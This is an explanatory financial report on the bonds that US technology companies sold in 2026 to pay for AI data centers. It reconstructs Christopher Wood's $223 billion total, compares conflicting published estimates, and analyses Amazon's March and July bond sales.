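# US technology companies' bond sales for AI in 2026: the $223 billion figure and its effects

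## How technology companies borrow, and why AI spending outgrew their cash

In early September 2026, Christopher Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, reported that the largest US technology companies had raised $223 billion from bond sales so far that year, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. According to the Free Press Journal's *US Tech Giants' AI Boom Drives $223 Billion Bond Surge* (2026), Wood linked the borrowing to the data centers, chips and electricity that artificial intelligence requires, and argued that it was competing with government borrowing and adding to inflation.

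Investors call these companies hyperscalers because they run cloud data centers at the largest scale. The usual five are Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta (Facebook's parent), Microsoft and Oracle. For most of the past decade, they paid for buildings and machines with money from their businesses. Together they sold about $35 billion of bonds a year between 2020 and 2024, according to *Economics and markets*, a commentary for the fund manager Vanguard (Baynes, 2026).

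### A bond sale from start to finish

A bond is a loan that the lender can sell to someone else. Whoever holds the bond collects interest at a fixed rate (the coupon) and gets the original sum back on a set date (the maturity).

The company's finance department first decides how much to raise, in which currency and for how long. Large borrowers usually split a sale into parts with different maturities, because a life insurer with pensions to pay in 2056 wants a longer bond than a fund that wants its money back in three years. Amazon's sale of about $37 billion in March 2026 had eleven parts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Tech companies tap debt markets to fund AI and cloud expansion*. The hyperscalers have favored long maturities. Alphabet sold fixed-rate dollar bonds with an average maturity of about 20 years in November 2025, and a 100-year bond in pounds in February 2026.

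According to Baynes, companies sell long bonds because they spread the cost of a building program over the years in which it should pay off, leave the company's cash free, and, for a company with a high credit rating, cost less than selling shares. TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* adds that debt of 30 to 50 years suits data centers because they have long economic lives. That is truer of the building than of the equipment inside it. About 60 percent of Alphabet's planned spending for 2026 is for servers, according to S&P Global (2026), and the bond manager PIMCO points out that the useful life of AI hardware shortens with each new generation of chips. A company that buys servers with a 40-year bond will have replaced them many times before it repays the debt.

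TwentyFour also compares a 20-year average return on invested capital of 17.75 percent with borrowing costs of 5.5 to 7 percent, and concludes that borrowing makes financial sense. But that average comes from past investments, and nobody yet knows whether the data centers of 2026 will match it.

Next the company hires a group of banks and files a prospectus with the US securities regulator, the legal document that sets out the terms. On the day of the sale the banks announce the parts and suggest a price for each. Fund managers, insurers and pension funds reply with the amounts they would buy, which the banks record in the order book. For a well-known company this usually takes less than a day.

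Bankers quote the order book as a multiple of the amount on sale. In the US market, hyperscaler sales drew orders averaging 3.5 to 4.5 times the amount on sale in the first half of 2026, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Can credit markets absorb the AI buildout*, while the first surprise sale of the second half drew only 1.4 times. Order books tend to overstate demand because investors who expect to receive a fraction of what they ask for will ask for more, so a drop in the multiple is more informative than its level.

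### The price of a bond, in numbers

Suppose a company with a strong credit rating wants to borrow $5 billion for ten years. Suppose also that ten-year US government bonds, called Treasuries, yield 4.50 percent. A bond's yield is the annual return to a buyer who holds it until it is repaid. The company has older bonds with about ten years left, which trade at a yield of 5.12 percent. The difference, 0.62 of a percentage point, is the company's spread. Traders measure spreads in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so this spread is 62 basis points.

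The banks open the sale by suggesting a spread of 95 basis points. Investors put in orders for $20 billion, four times the amount on sale. With that many buyers the banks can cut the spread to 70; some investors drop out, enough remain, and the sale closes there:

4.50 percent (Treasury yield) + 0.70 percent (spread) = 5.20 percent (yield on the new bond)

The company will pay $260 million a year in interest. The US government would have paid $225 million on the same sum, so the spread costs the company $35 million a year. The company's older bonds implied a spread of 62 basis points, but the new bond's spread is 70. The extra 8 basis points are the new-issue concession, which encourages investors to buthe new bond instead of an old one. One basis point on $5 billion is $500,000 a year, so the concession costs $4 million a year and $40 million over the life of the bond.

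From then on, investors trade the bond among themselves. Suppose several other technology companies sell bonds soon afterwards, and buyers begin to want a spread of 80 basis points, which raises the yield they require to 5.30 percent. Because the bond's coupon is only 5.20 percent, its price falls to about $99.24 per $100 of face value, and the first buyers have a paper loss of about $38 million. The company still pays the same interest on this bond, but at its next sale investors will start from 5.30 percent and may want a concession on top.

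Much of the spread depends on the borrower's credit rating, an agency's opinion of how likely the borrower is to repay. The agency S&P's grades run from AAA down through AA, A, BBB and below, with plus and minus signs marking smaller steps. Bonds rated BBB- or better count as investment grade. Lower-rated bonds are called high-yield or "junk", and many insurers and pension funds have rules that restrict holding them. If the invented company were rated BBB and had to offer a spread of 150 basis points, it would pay 6.00 percent on its ten-year bonds, or $300 million a year instead of $260 million.

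### Capital expenditure against cash flow

Technology companies turned to borrowing mostly because their capital expenditure outgrew their operating cash flow. Operating cash flow is the money a business brings in over a period after paying staff, suppliers and taxes. Capital expenditure, or capex, is what it spends on long-lasting assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Operating cash flow minus capex is free cash flow, which the company can save, pay out to shareholders or use to buy other firms.

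Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers* reproduces a series that Vanguard calculated from Bloomberg data. The five companies' combined capex was $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, and analysts expected about $777 billion for 2026. Their operating cash flow grew too, but from a base that could not keep up. In February 2026 the financial writer Richter, in *AMZN, GOOG, MSFT, META, ORCL Plan $700 Billion in Largely AI-Related Capex*, set out where each company stood:

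| Company | Credit rating | Operating cash flow, 2025 | Cash and short-term investments, end of 2025 | Capex planned for 2026, as of February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | AA+ | $165 billion | $127 billion | $175–185 billion |
| Amazon | AA- | $139 billion | $126 billion | $200 billion |
| Microsoft | AAA | $136 billion | $95 billion | $145–150 billion |
| Meta | AA- | $115 billion | $82 billion | $135 billion |
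| Oracle | BBB | $20 billion | $16 billion | $42 billion |

Every one of the five planned to spend more in 2026 than its operations had brought in the year before, and Oracle planned to spend twice as much. Together they had taken in $575 billion in 2025, so that year's capex used up 72 percent of it. To cover $777 billion from the same source, operating cash flow would have to grow by 35 percent in a year. (The sum is rough, since Microsoft's accounting year ends in June and Oracle's in May.)

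Since February, Alphabet has raised its capital spending plans to between $195 billion and $205 billion, and Amazon has raised its plans to $220 billion. According to their accounts, the gap between operating cash flow and capital spending closed quickly. Amazon's capital spending here is net of proceeds from equipment sales and incentives, which is how the company calculates free cash flow.

| Company and period | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow |
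|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2024 | $125.3 billion | $52.5 billion | $72.8 billion |
| Alphabet, 2025 | $164.7 billion | $91.4 billion | $73.3 billion |
| Alphabet, January to September 2026 | $127.1 billion | $132.0 billion | -$4.8 billion |
| Amazon, 2024 | $115.9 billion | $77.7 billion | $38.2 billion |
| Amazon, 2025 | $139.5 billion | $128.3 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Amazon, 12 months to June 2026 | $161.4 billion | $169.0 billion | -$7.6 billion |

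Free cash flow has therefore turned negative at Alphabet and Amazon. Alphabet's was -$5.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and -$9.1 billion in the third (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Amazon's was -$42.4 billion for the twelve months to September, far lower than for the twelve months to June (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

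Both companies were highly profitable throughout. A company pays for a server when it buys it, but accountants spread the cost over the years the server is used. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet deducted $8.4 billion of depreciation from its profit but spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Profit can also include gains on investments, which bring in no cash until the company sells them. Amazon (2026) reported net income of $62.6 billion for the second quarter, but that included $53.4 billion of pre-tax income from outside its operations, mainly from its investments in the AI company Anthropic.

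AI has also weighed on operating cash flow. Alphabet now sells systems built around its own AI chips and books the unsold ones as inventory. Building up inventory lowers operating cash flow but doesn't affect capex. Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September. At the end of June, the company also still owed $29.1 billion for property and equipment it had already recorded, about twice as much as six months earlier.

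The shortage of cash does not explain all of the borrowing. Alphabet's debt began to climb in 2025, when it still had $73 billion left after capex. The cash flow statement in its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for that year shows that it raised $64.6 billion in new debt and repaid $32.4 billion. It also spent $45.7 billion on share buybacks and $10.0 billion on dividends, and its holdings of cash and securities grew by $31 billion. It could have paid for everything it built that year without selling bonds if it had paid shareholders less or held a smaller reserve. That was no longer possible by 2026, when Alphabet bought back no shares in the first nine months.

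### How much of the buildout bonds pay for

Commentators often say that bonds now pay for most of the construction. *Big Tech's $750 Billion AI Debt Binge* (Ehsan, June 2026) relays a CNBC segment that put 2026 spending at about $750 billion, with most of the money coming from the bond market.

The figures do not support this. Wood's $223 billion is about 29 percent of the $777 billion that analysts expected the five companies to spend in 2026, but it covers only roughly eight months of borrowing. Eight months of spending at that annual rate would be $518 billion, which puts the share at 43 percent, or somewhat higher because spending rose during the year. J.P. Morgan Asset Management expected the five to issue $279 billion of bonds over the full year, which would be 36 percent of the year's capital spending.

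Nor is the share rising as steeply as the dollar amounts. By J.P. Morgan's count the companies sold $17 billion of bonds in 2024, equal to 7 percent of that year's capex, and $109 billion in 2025, equal to 26 percent. The big change came in 2025. In 2026 borrowing and spending have both shot up, and the ratio between them has moved less. (Other firms count the bonds differently and arrive at lower totals.)

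The claim is more plausible if "the bond market" means all AI-related debt, including borrowing by chip makers, data center developers and utilities. Baynes cites estimates of $300 billion to $570 billion for that wider group in 2026. But the $777 billion excludes the wider group's own spending, so dividing the group's debt by that figure would exaggerate the share.

All these percentages are also based on the assumption that every dollar from a bond goes into capex, which the companies have not promised. In a prospectus, borrowers like these usually describe the use of proceeds only as "general corporate purposes". Alphabet uses that phrase for all the bonds it sold in 2025, and its filing for the November sale lists repaying existing debt as one of the purposes. The proceeds go into the same accounts as revenue from advertising and cloud services, so nobody can trace the money from a particular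 bond to particular chips.

In the first half of 2026, Alphabet's operations brought in $84.9 billion and its capex was $80.6 billion, so on paper the data centers needed no outside money. In the same six months, Alphabet (2026) raised $56.2 billion from debt and $49.6 billion from common and preferred shares. It spent $33.7 billion on acquisitions and $22.1 billion on securities that do not trade on a market, chiefly stakes in private companies, and ended June with $25.2 billion more cash than it had in January. These accounts are consistent with the bonds paying for acquisitions and Google's advertising paying for data centers, but also with the reverse.

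Amazon's capex in those six months exceeded its operating cash flow by $24.9 billion, about a quarter of what it spent on property and equipment. It raised $67.0 billion of long-term debt, about 2.7 times that shortfall, and put $39.8 billion into acquisitions, private stakes and similar items. Over the half-year, Amazon and Alphabet both borrowed much more than they needed for their data centers, partly to invest in other firms and, in Alphabet's case, partly to hold cash for larger bills to come. Alphabet would have to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion between October and December to meet its full-year plan.

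### Other sources of money

Besides operating cash flow and bonds, the buildout draws on several other sources.

- **Cash:** the five companies held about $446 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025, on Richter's figures, with more than half of it at Alphabet and Amazon.
- **Shares:** Alphabet announced $84.8 billion of share sales in June 2026, including $10 billion to the investment company Berkshire Hathaway.
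- **Leases:** a company can rent a data center instead of building one, and by May 2026 the hyperscalers had signed leases worth $822 billion in future payments that did not yet appear on their balance sheets, according to PIMCO.
- **Loans:** banks lend to the developers who put up data centers, and J.P. Morgan Asset Management expects many of these projects to refinance with investment-grade bonds once they are complete and earning money.
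- **Separate financing companies:** Meta arranged $27 billion of debt for a data center in Louisiana through a company set up for the purpose, which keeps the debt off Meta's own balance sheet.

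## What the $223 billion figure counts

The $223 billion figure comes from *GREED & fear*, a newsletter for Jefferies clients by Christopher Wood, the firm's head of equity strategy. In the early September 2026 issue, he cited the technology companies' borrowing when he repeated his advice to hold gold and gold-mining stocks instead of long-term US government bonds. According to 5paisa's *AI Boom Fuels Borrowing Surge as Tech Giants Raise $223 Billion* (2026), Wood thinks that the US Treasury now does more than the Federal Reserve to keep yields from rising too far, and that heavy company borrowing makes this harder. He also estimated that AI spending has supplied nearly half of recent US growth.

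5paisa and the Free Press Journal report the note's totals for 2026 and 2025 and one other figure from it, the $29 billion that Alphabet alone raised in August. Neither outlet lists the companies or currencies included, or names the source of the data. Those details matter because analysts and news organizations published totals for AI borrowing between July and October that ranged from $132 billion to about $500 billion.

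### How the total adds up

Wood's figure probably builds on the same numbers as a Reuters count from July. Murugaboopathy (2026) used data from LSEG, a financial data company, and found that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had sold about $194 billion of bonds by July 7, compared with roughly $108 billion in all of 2025. Wood gives the same figure for 2025. Prior (2026) reports in *Big Tech's AI Borrowing Binge Hits Record Levels* that the four companies' total was still $194 billion in early August.

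Alphabet then sold $25 billion of dollar bonds, as Dina reported in *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out* (2026). Later in the month it sold its first Australian dollar bonds, which raised A$5.5 billion ($3.89 billion), according to Tuoi Tre News' *Alphabet raises $3.9 billion in inaugural Australian dollar bond* (2026). The two sales total $28.9 billion, which matches Wood's $29 billion for August. Adding them to $194 billion gives $222.9 billion.

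The totals for other dates also add up, since each exceeds the one before it by about the size of the bond sale in between. 24/7 Wall St.'s *In 5 Months, Big Tech Has Borrowed More* (2026) gives a total to the end of May from the data company Dealogic, and GlobalCapital's *Hyperscaler hybrids* (2026) gives one for early June from the research firm CreditSights. *科技巨头融资洪流屡创纪录，30年期美债收益率创近20年来新高! AI超级周期迈入“资本即算力”新阶段* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, gives a Bloomberg total for mid-August.

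| Up to | Total for 2026 | Sale since the previous total | Data from |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of May | $159 billion | | Dealogic |
| Early June | $169 billion | Amazon, C$14 billion (about $10 billion) | CreditSights |
| July 7 | $194 billion | Amazon, $25 billion | LSEG |
| August 17 | Nearly $220 billion | Alphabet, $25 billion | Bloomberg |
| End of August | $223 billion | Alphabet, A$5.5 billion ($3.9 billion) | Wood |

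No published source confirms that Wood reached his total this way, so the reconstruction is an inference. But five totals would be unlikely to match this closely if they measured different things.

The $223 billion figure appears to be the value of all bonds that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle sold in their own names, in any currency, between January and August 2026. Microsoft, the fifth company in the group, sold no bonds in that period, so the total is the same whether or not a source includes it. The figure is gross, so it does not subtract old bonds the companies repaid. It excludes bank loans, leases and the debt of separate financing companies, such as the one behind Meta's data center in Louisiana.

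### Other totals published in 2026

Some of the other totals cover only hyperscaler bonds, and others cover AI-related debt in general. Baynes, at Vanguard, counted US bonds from the five hyperscalers. The Wall Street Journal's count, which 许 reports in *美AI巨头发债2440亿较去年翻倍，债市喊撑不住了*, covers those five and two more companies. 中财网's *AI债务发行爆棚 科技巨头2026年已达4890亿美元* (2026) gives the July total from Goldman Sachs, which set out to measure all AI-related debt. 董 reports Bloomberg's October total in *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录*, and The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026) gives one from the news agency AFP. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives two later totals, one of them from the Federal Reserve.

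| Total | Compiled by | Up to | Borrowers | Currencies | Kinds of debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $132 billion | Vanguard | July 31 | Five hyperscalers | Dollars | Bonds |
| $223 billion | Wood | End of August | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle (inferred) | All (inferred) | Bonds |
| $244 billion | Wall Street Journal | Mid-July | The same four, Nvidia and SpaceX | All | Bonds |
| Nearly $368 billion | Bloomberg | Late October | Cloud companies and data center developers | All | Investment-grade and junk bonds |
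| $489 billion | Goldman Sachs | July | Hyperscalers and the wider AI industry | All, apparently | Bonds and, apparently, loans |
| About $500 billion | AFP | Early October | "Tech sector" | Not given | "Borrowing", not defined |
| $599 billion | Not named | Late November | AI-related borrowers worldwide | All | Bonds, loans and private debt |
| Over $680 billion | Federal Reserve | October | Borrowers related to advanced computing | Not given | Public deals and some private ones |

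**Vanguard's $132 billion.** Currency explains the gap between this total and the $194 billion that LSEG had counted by July. In early June, CreditSights put hyperscaler bonds at $107 billion in the home market and $62 billion in euros, pounds, yen, Swiss francs and Canadian dollars. Amazon's $25 billion sale in July raises the home figure to $132 billion, and adding back the $62 billion gives $194 billion. (Baynes mentions Alphabet's 100-year bond as one of the sales in the Vanguard total, but Alphabet sold that bond in pounds, and the sum works only without it.)

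By the same method, about $157 billion of Wood's $223 billion was in dollars and $66 billion in other currencies. This somewhat weakens his argument about competition with the US government, which borrows only in dollars. Bonds in other currencies still compete with government debt, though, because large investors can move money between currencies.

The Wall Street Journal's total was $244 billion because it followed investors who also class the chip maker Nvidia and the rocket company SpaceX as hyperscalers. Nvidia, SpaceX and Amazon had each sold $25 billion of bonds in the preceding weeks. Adding the $50 billion from Nvidia and SpaceX to the four companies' $194 billion gives $244 billion.

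S&P Global's total of $225 billion by late July is close to Wood's but measures something different, covering hyperscalers and "related entities like Nvidia" (Fortune, 2026). An earlier S&P total, $255 billion for the five hyperscalers in June, was higher because it also included money from selling shares, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026).

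In a podcast, Goldman Sachs (2026) put hyperscaler bonds at $194 billion, or 40 percent of the $489 billion in AI-related debt it tracks. The other $295 billion or so came from the rest of the industry. For example, data center developers borrow heavily in the junk bond market, and some companies use leveraged loans, which are loans to borrowers that already carry a lot of debt.

Bloomberg's total of $368 billion came three months after Goldman's but is $121 billion smaller. Bloomberg counted only bonds sold by cloud companies and data center developers, so it excluded loans and probably chip makers. If hyperscaler bonds were about $229 billion by then, the developers and smaller cloud companies had sold roughly $139 billion. EconoTimes describes the $368 billion as investment-grade bonds only, but according to the account of Bloomberg's data, it includes junk bonds.

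AFP attributed $500 billion of borrowing to "Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and others", but bonds sold by the largest companies came to less than half of that, and Microsoft had sold none. The figure fits the series for global AI-related debt, which reached $599 billion in late November. According to 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026), $80 billion of that came in November, which leaves $519 billion at the end of October. Goldman's count had already reached $489 billion in July, so it probably used a wider definition.

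The Federal Reserve's total is larger still. It includes Rule 144A securities, which companies can sell to large institutions without registering them for public sale, but excludes debt sold directly to a small group of investors under another exemption. EconoTimes warns against treating the $599 billion as part of the $680 billion, since each may include debt that the other lacks.

The five hyperscalers owed about $350 billion in July, after their debt had doubled in five years. *Big Tech's AI debt hits $350bn and heads to Europe* (Dina, 2026) takes the $350 billion figure from Bloomberg. The total includes bonds from earlier years, so it can't be compared with sales in 2026.

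### Why 2025 appears as $93, $108 and $121 billion

The same differences explain the totals for 2025. Vanguard's $93 billion covers US bonds. Goldman describes its $108 billion as a worldwide total, so the extra $15 billion is probably bonds in other currencies. Reuters, Dealogic and the Wall Street Journal also use $108 billion.

The $121 billion figure comes from Bank of America. Fortune (2025) reported in November that this figure included $27 billion that a separate company had borrowed for Meta's data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Without that deal, the total is $94 billion, within $1 billion of Vanguard's. Bank of America therefore seems to have counted off-balance-sheet debt and left out foreign bonds.

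Taking the 2026 and 2025 totals from different sources gives the wrong growth rate. Based on Wood's two figures, which appear to share a definition, bond sales in the first eight months of 2026 were 2.1 times the 2025 total. Dividing his $223 billion by Vanguard's $93 billion would give 2.4, and dividing Vanguard's $132 billion by Bank of America's $121 billion would give 1.1.

### AI's share of the bond market

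Estimates of AI's share of corporate bond sales also vary widely. According to Vanguard, the five hyperscalers accounted for 11 percent of US investment-grade bond sales in 2026 up to July 31. Their share was 6 percent in 2025 and 2 percent in 2024, according to figures published in Chief Investment Officer.

Adding Nvidia and SpaceX raises the share to almost 15 percent. Webull (2026) cites Bloomberg data showing that the six companies had sold $182 billion of investment-grade dollar bonds, $50 billion more than Vanguard's figure of $132 billion, and accounted for more than half of the growth in the market's total sales. Goldman Sachs counts every investment-grade borrower linked to AI and puts the share at 18 percent, up from 7 percent in 2025 and 1 percent in 2024.

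The 40 percent figure, also from Goldman, covers only investment-grade bonds that run for 15 years or more. AI companies have a much larger share of these bonds than of the whole market because they prefer long maturities. This figure is unrelated to the 40 percent of AI-related debt that the hyperscalers sold themselves. The share of long-term bonds is the most useful one for Wood's argument because he is concerned with long-term government bonds, and a pension fund or life insurer looking for a 30-year investment might buy either corporate or government bonds.

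AFP quotes Chris Della Fave of the advisory firm Post Oak Group as estimating that AI accounts for 25 percent of "all corporate bond issuance", up from 4 percent two years earlier, but does not define the share. He may have divided the roughly $500 billion of AI borrowing by the $1.9 trillion of US corporate bonds sold through August, a total that *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) cites from the industry association SIFMA. That gives 26 percent. If he used this method, the share is too high, because the $500 billion probably includes loans and foreign debt that are not in the $1.9 trillion.

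AI companies' share of bond sales also rises when analysts use net sales, which are new bonds minus the old ones that borrowers repaid. Suppose companies sell $100 billion of bonds in a year and repay $75 billion, so net sales are $25 billion. An AI company that sells $7 billion and repays nothing has 7 percent of gross sales but 28 percent of net sales. For 2025, Goldman put AI's share of gross sales at 7 percent, while Christian Hantel of the asset manager Vontobel put its share of net investment-grade sales in dollars at about 30 percent, according to Portfolio Adviser's *AI debt issuance is ‘transforming’ the corporate bond market*. The net share is a better guide to how much extra money investors had to find, because they can use the repayments on old bonds to buy new ones.

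The share of all bonds sold worldwide is much smaller. Governments, banks and companies had sold $6.61 trillion of bonds by late October, and Bloomberg's $368 billion is 5.6 percent of that.

### The total by December 2026

The brokerage Tianfeng Securities counted $228.8 billion of bonds from the five hyperscalers up to October 8, according to 金融界's *五大云厂商2026年至今发债2288亿美元，此前2018至2024年各年均未超过500亿美元* (2026).

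The latest breakdown by company is from November 30. Brill, who runs investment-grade bond funds at Invesco, put the year's sales at these amounts:

| Company | In dollars | In other currencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $63 billion | About $36 billion | About $99 billion |
| Alphabet | $45 billion | About $35 billion | About $80 billion |
| Meta | $25 billion | | $25 billion |
| Oracle | $25 billion | | $25 billion |
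| Microsoft | | | None |
| All five | $158 billion | About $71 billion | About $229 billion |

That is $6 billion more than Wood's total, and nearly all of the difference is in Amazon's foreign bonds. Amazon may have made another sale abroad, or Brill may have used different exchange rates.

Brill's total is also almost identical to Tianfeng's from seven weeks earlier, even though November was the second-busiest month of the year for AI-related debt. Either the hyperscalers sold almost nothing in those weeks or Brill's figures stop before the end of November. On November 28, EconoTimes gave a range of $228 billion to $296 billion for the five companies, without a breakdown. The hyperscalers had therefore sold at least about $229 billion of bonds by the start of December, and possibly much more. Goldman Sachs had expected roughly $250 billion for all of 2026 and $400 billion for 2027.

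## Amazon: a record sale in March and a harder one in July

Amazon, the largest borrower in Brill's count, mostly paid off old debt until late 2025 and sold no bonds between 2022 and November 2025. At the end of 2025 it owed $68.0 billion on its bonds, including $15 billion from the November sale. Over the next eleven months it sold more than $68.0 billion of new bonds.

Two large spending plans explain the change. In February Amazon announced about $200 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, and it had also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts in April that the company's cloud business pays cash for data center land, power, buildings and chips six months to two years before it earns a profit on them, according to Gerut (2026), in *Amazon’s $25 billion ‘surprise’ bond sale dangled extra yield*.

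### March: $53.8 billion in two days

On Monday, March 9, war in the Middle East pushed oil prices up by 30 percent, and no company sold new bonds in the US market. Prices steadied overnight in Asia and Europe, and Amazon announced a sale in dollars and euros at about 7:30 on Tuesday morning, New York time. IFR's *Amazon makes market history with largest corporate bond sale ever* (2026) explains that the banks sold the dollar bonds first because they thought those would set a better tone in a nervous market. They sold the euro bonds on Wednesday.

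Amazon had aimed to raise $25 billion to $30 billion in the dollar part of the sale. Orders reached about $126 billion, according to the trade magazine Treasury & Risk, and Amazon raised $37 billion. The amounts and interest rates below come from *Amazon.com $37 billion notes offering*, a notice by Davis Polk, the law firm that advised the banks. The opening spreads come from Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) files to sell corporate debt*.

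| Maturity | Amount | Interest rate | Opening spread over Treasuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $1.75 billion | Floating | |
| 2 years | $2.25 billion | 3.850% | 55 basis points |
| 3 years | $1 billion | Floating | |
| 3 years | $3 billion | 4.000% | 65 |
| 5 years | $5 billion | 4.250% | 80 |
| 7 years | $4 billion | 4.550% | 90 |
| 10 years | $6 billion | 4.875% | 100 |
| 20 years | $2.5 billion | 5.650% | 120 |
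| 30 years | $5.5 billion | 5.800% | 130 |
| 40 years | $3 billion | 5.950% | 145 |
| 50 years | $3 billion | 6.050% | 155 |

The fixed-rate bonds cost Amazon about $1.71 billion a year in interest, an average of 5.0 percent. The banks cut the spread on the 50-year bond from 155 basis points to 130 during the day, and very few investors dropped out. Final orders came to about $119 billion, or 3.2 times the amount on sale.

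On Wednesday Amazon sold its first euro bonds, in eight parts with maturities of 2 to 38 years. It had planned to raise at least €10 billion and raised €14.5 billion ($16.8 billion).

MUFG's *Corporate Credit Notably Resilient to Formidable Structural Headwinds* (2026), a research note from the Japanese bank, lists the records the sale set, excluding bond sales by banks and carmakers' lending arms. It was the largest corporate bond financing in history, the largest corporate sale in euros, and the largest dollar sale by a company not funding an acquisition. The final order book also beat the previous record, Meta's $116 billion. The record for total financing depends on combining the dollar and euro sales. Verizon, the previous record holder, raised its $49 billion in 2013 entirely in dollars, and Amazon's dollar portion alone ranks fourth.

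Amazon paid the banks one-time fees of $84.7 million on the dollar part, or 0.23 percent of the amount borrowed. IFR expected them to earn more than €50 million on the euro part as well. JP Morgan led a group of at least 27 banks.

Amazon had to offer attractive terms to sell this much. *Amazon's Mega Bond Sale Is Cheap* (2026), a Bloomberg column on Advisor Perspectives, argued during the sale that the bonds were cheap, meaning they had a high yield, because there were so many of them. The timing may also have inflated the orders. Investors had just been through a day with nothing to buy, and several quoted by Treasury & Risk saw a profitable company as a refuge from war and government deficits. Comparisons with March may therefore make demand at later sales look weaker than it was.

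### Swiss francs and Canadian dollars

Amazon then turned to smaller markets. In May it sold 2.82 billion Swiss francs of bonds in six parts, according to Stanciuc's *Amazon raises C$14 billion in record Canadian dollar bond sale* (2026). In June it raised C$14 billion ($10.04 billion) in five parts, with maturities from 2029 to 2056. That broke the Canadian record of C$8.5 billion, which Alphabet had set a month earlier, according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon sets record with C$14 billion Canadian bond sale* (2026). Wealth Professional's *Tech giant raises $14 billion in Canada's largest corporate bond sale* reports C$28 billion of orders, twice the amount on sale.

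### July: why the order book has two sizes

On July 7, four weeks after the Canadian sale, Amazon returned to the dollar market with a $25 billion sale that Bank of America called a "surprise". Nvidia's and SpaceX's bond sales in June had already left investors with a lot of technology debt. Borrowers as strong as Amazon also give little warning. After the November 2025 sales, an investor told Hoffman and Laniyan, in *US IG Wrap*, that such companies don't speak to banks before they announce a deal.

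The new bonds had eight parts, with maturities of 3 to 40 years and fixed interest rates between 4.60 and 6.25 percent. To sell the longest ones, Amazon offered a concession of 18 to 21 basis points. Bank of America judged the bonds' performance the weakest of any new hyperscaler bond since Meta's $30 billion sale in October 2025. The bank wrote that "investors are pushing back", but did not think the resistance was serious yet.

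Some reports put the orders at 2.5 times the amount on sale and others at 1.6 times. Both figures are correct, but they come from different moments in the same day. An order in a bond sale is conditional. A fund might want $200 million of the 40-year bond at a spread of 145 basis points, $100 million at 135 and nothing at 125. While the banks were still advertising the wider spread, orders peaked at $62 billion, which is 2.5 times $25 billion. The banks then cut the spread on the 40-year bond by about 20 basis points, and investors withdrew about $21 billion of orders across the sale. According to GlobalCapital's *The hyperscaler hype could be fading*, almost $41 billion remained, or 1.6 times the amount on sale. (J.P. Morgan Asset Management's 1.4 times for the first surprise sale of the second half probably refers to this sale too, and would mean about $35 billion of orders.)

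The final multiple is the better measure of demand, because only the final orders were for bonds at the price Amazon paid. It is also important to compare like with like. Gerut sets July's 2.5 times against 3.2 times in March, but the first is a peak and the second a final figure. Amazon's last three dollar bond sales compare as follows:

| Sale | Amount | Peak orders | Final orders | Orders withdrawn |
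|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $15 billion | About $80 billion (5.3 times) | About $40 billion (2.7 times) | About 50% |
| March 2026 | $37 billion | $126 billion (3.4 times) | $119 billion (3.2 times) | 6% |
| July 2026 | $25 billion | $62 billion (2.5 times) | $41 billion (1.6 times) | 34% |

Measured the same way for both sales, the ratio of final orders to bonds sold halved between March and July. Far fewer investors placed orders in July to begin with, though the share who then withdrew was smaller than in November. One investor told GlobalCapital that there was less urgency to chase each deal as the companies sold more bonds, and another that buyers could wait for a cheaper one. In November, a banker had similarly told Hoffman and Laniyan that people knew Amazon would probably be back the following year.

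The spreads on Amazon's bonds over Treasuries changed less between March and July than the orders did. *Latest Amazon bond demand cools after March debt sale* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Transport Topics, puts the final spread on July's 40-year bond at about 125 basis points. March's 40-year spread can be calculated from that month's 50-year bond, which paid 6.05 percent at a spread of 130 basis points, implying a Treasury yield of about 4.75 percent. Banks measure both maturities against the same Treasury because the US government sells nothing longer than 30 years. March's 40-year bond paid 5.95 percent, so its spread was about 120 basis points, about 5 less than in July.

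The 6.25 percent rate in July was probably for the 40-year bond. If so, Amazon paid 0.30 percentage points more than in March to borrow for the same length of time. About 0.25 points of that increase came from higher Treasury yields, which affected every borrower.

The concession of around 20 basis points is measured against Amazon's older bonds on the day, not against the March sale, so it is consistent with a 5-point rise in the spread since March. If the concession was about 20 points, the older long bonds were trading at a spread of roughly 105, because investors had bid up their prices since March. Amazon lost that improvement in the July sale, and its spread ended up close to the March level.

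### What 20 basis points cost Amazon

The yearly cost of the concession is simple to calculate:

$25 billion × 0.20 percent = $50 million a year

This is a high estimate, because it applies the concession on the longest bonds to all eight parts. Even so, it is small next to Amazon's other costs:

- **Interest:** at rates between 4.60 and 6.25 percent, the whole $25 billion costs between $1.15 billion and $1.56 billion a year.
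- **Treasury yields:** a rise of 0.25 of a percentage point costs $62.5 million a year on the same sum, more than the concession.
- **Capital expenditure:** $50 million is 0.025 percent of the $200 billion that Amazon then planned to spend in 2026. At that pace, the company spends $50 million in a little over two hours.

Amazon pays the concession for as long as the bonds are outstanding. Even if all of them ran for 40 years, the total would be $2 billion, or 1 percent of its planned capital expenditure for one year.

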